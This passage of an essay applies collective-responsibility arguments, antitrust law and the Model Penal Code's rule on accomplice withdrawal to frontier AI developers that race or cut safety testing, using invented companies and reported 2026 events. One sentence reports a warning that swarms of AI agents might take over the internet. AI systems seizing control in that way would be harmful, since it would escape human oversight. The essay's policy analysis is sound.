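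The classification can change what a company does, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if Alder and Birch both race, 5% if both hold back, and 22% if only Alder holds back, because Birch is the less careful company. If Alder expects Birch to race and I-reasons, it will race too, since 20% is better than 22%. If Alder we-reasons, it will hold back, because that is its part in the pattern that leads to 5%. But if Birch then races, the chance of disaster is 22%, the highest of the three.

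As competitors, the companies are a combination. Their leaders have publicly endorsed slowing down, so they may be a coalition in that respect, but only if a slower pace is a goal of each company and not just something its chief executive would welcome. Even as a combination, they have more options than racing and holding back. Alder could propose an inspection scheme that would give it grounds to expect restraint from Birch, and a company that does the best it can has to consider this option too. The duties Collins describes concern future action, and a company that neglects one is to blame for its own neglect. This supports Held's conclusion better, because it does not require the three companies to be a single agent.

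### How close the developers are to Held's pedestrians

Real developers meet Held's conditions far better than motorists do. The signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to meet regularly, and after so many public warnings from their own leaders and staff, they can hardly say they missed the danger.

The developers also broadly agree on what kind of body is missing. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by July the leaders of three developers had each proposed one that would set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about whether the government alone should have the final say. In Held's example, this kind of disagreement is the reason the pedestrians should organise, and it does not excuse them for doing nothing.

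Held's charge is that the companies failed to set up a way of deciding whether to slow down. For this charge, it is enough that someone obviously had to decide. Critics of a slowdown might reply that its benefits are far from obvious, but that would be a good answer only to the separate charge that the companies should have slowed down.

It is harder to say when this became obvious. Amodei thinks that proposals to pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. If he is right, the developers had a fair excuse in 2023 and lost it sometime before the summer of 2026.

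The comparison has limits. The pedestrians could have saved the man with almost no sacrifice, while a developer that slowed down could lose a great deal of money. Some developers are also in China and did not sign the Accord. The companies have organised to some extent, since they share safety information and have agreed to audits. Held's criticism therefore applies mainly to the speed of development, which they have no common way of deciding. Unlike the pedestrians, they have the excuse that an agreement might be illegal.

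### The antitrust dispute

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to restrict output usually belong to this group, and Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

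The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers pause work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Felstead assesses four versions of this scheme in his earlier paper.

| Version | What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
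| Pausing agreement | They contract to have their models tested, report failures to one another and pause | High, because a court may see a plain restriction of output |
| Mutual auditor | Each contracts separately with the same auditor, and pauses if its own or another developer's model fails | In between, because one company's failure still stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | They pause because the law makes them | None |

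A pause is more reliable if Alder and Birch specify what triggers it, inspect each other and penalise cheating, but these measures are legally dangerous because they leave clear evidence of an agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still have to expect years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

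In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think the companies needed to wait for an exemption. Senators had already, at one stage, secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The companies' later request seems to have been wider. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

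The legal risk was real. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result. They said the agreement was made largely on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. Public endorsements on the same day are weak evidence of an agreement if the court requires more than parallel conduct, as in *Twombly*. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

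Lawyers say that AI companies can already cooperate on safety in several ways. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Felstead (2026) names several routes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. A statute on joint research guarantees that courts will judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, although it excludes agreements to restrict output. Another law exempts the exchange of information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review, in which the department gives its view of how the law applies to a proposed plan.

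The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and by July 2026 they were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the Chamber asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow down needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would have welcomed guidance. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety under existing law. Another warned against ever letting officials trade competition for safety, because advocates of other social goals would soon ask for the same treatment.

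Critics suspect that safety is a pretext for seeking an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, speaking in a personal capacity, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" but also proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. One of the Chamber's experts recalled that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

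The suspicion is reasonable, because the same agreement could make the public safer and the companies richer. If Alder and Birch agreed on a limit that Cedar could not afford to meet, they would have one fewer careless competitor and could also raise their prices. A sincere proposal would therefore differ from a cartel by letting newcomers join on equal terms, keeping the talks off prices and customers, and having someone outside the industry decide when a pause ends.

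Even if every request for an exemption were a pretext, the companies would still have to answer Held's argument. The law makes one kind of organising risky, a private agreement to restrict output, but it still lets a developer slow down alone, submit a plan for review or ask for a law that would bind it along with everyone else. A company that says the law prevented it from coordinating should be able to show the plan it submitted and the answer it received.

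### How an accomplice withdraws

A developer that already contributes to a rival's recklessness may want to stop. Criminal law has a rule for accomplices who change their minds. Under section 2.06(6) of the Model Penal Code, people are no longer accomplices if they end their complicity before the principal commits the offence and either wholly deprive their earlier help of its effect or make a proper effort to prevent the crime, such as giving the police timely warning. An accomplice who lent a gang a drill can take it back, but one who told the gang how to open the safe has to call the police or try to prevent the burglary in some other way, because he cannot take back the advice.

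The rule applies to Alder only by analogy, since courts would probably not regard Alder as an accomplice. It is still a useful test because it distinguishes ending a contribution from regretting it.

**Unilateral restraint** ends new contributions and is lawful. If Alder has publicly cut its tests to five weeks, it can restore them. But this does not fully reverse the effect if Birch has already copied the cut, and Alder cannot take back a method it has published. Whether stopping altogether would help depends partly on who stops. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader can be more careful the further ahead it is, so if Birch is ahead, a pause by Alder would let Birch be safer. But if Birch paused until Alder caught up, neither could maintain any safety. The model therefore supports restraint by the company that is behind, and gives some support to Anthropic's objection,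 quoted by Felstead, that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is".

Felstead also quotes Anthropic's statement that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A conditional pledge like this does not end the company's participation until others meet the condition, just as a lookout who promises to go home if the rest of the gang does is still a lookout while they stay. The pledge is worth more if the company works to make the condition achievable, for example by letting in inspectors who could confirm that it had stopped. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a step of this kind, although they could not confirm that anyone else had stopped.

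**Warning the public** comes closest to calling the police, but the Code requires a timely warning to people who can prevent the offence. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. That warning may lead to better laws, but it does not identify any company's reckless decision. If Alder knew that Birch was about to release an almost untested model, it would have to name the model to a regulator and explain its concern. The Code would also require Alder to end its own contribution, so if Alder issued warnings but kept setting the example Birch was following, it would not have withdrawn.

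**Support for binding rules** could also count as a proper effort to prevent the wrong. Young, Williams and Held would ask this of the companies too, and it avoids the antitrust problem because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A company can best answer such critics by supporting rules that would burden it, and by continuing to support them when they have a real chance of becoming law. Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress was about to require pauses, so a company cannot rely on this effort alone while its conduct still encourages a rival to cut corners.

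Alder could combine these steps by restoring its tests, telling regulators what it knows about Birch's tests, and supporting a law that sets a minimum amount of testing for both. If it does so before Birch decides how long to test its next model, it has a good claim to have withdrawn from that decision. It would still have to answer for its part in the cut Birch has already made.
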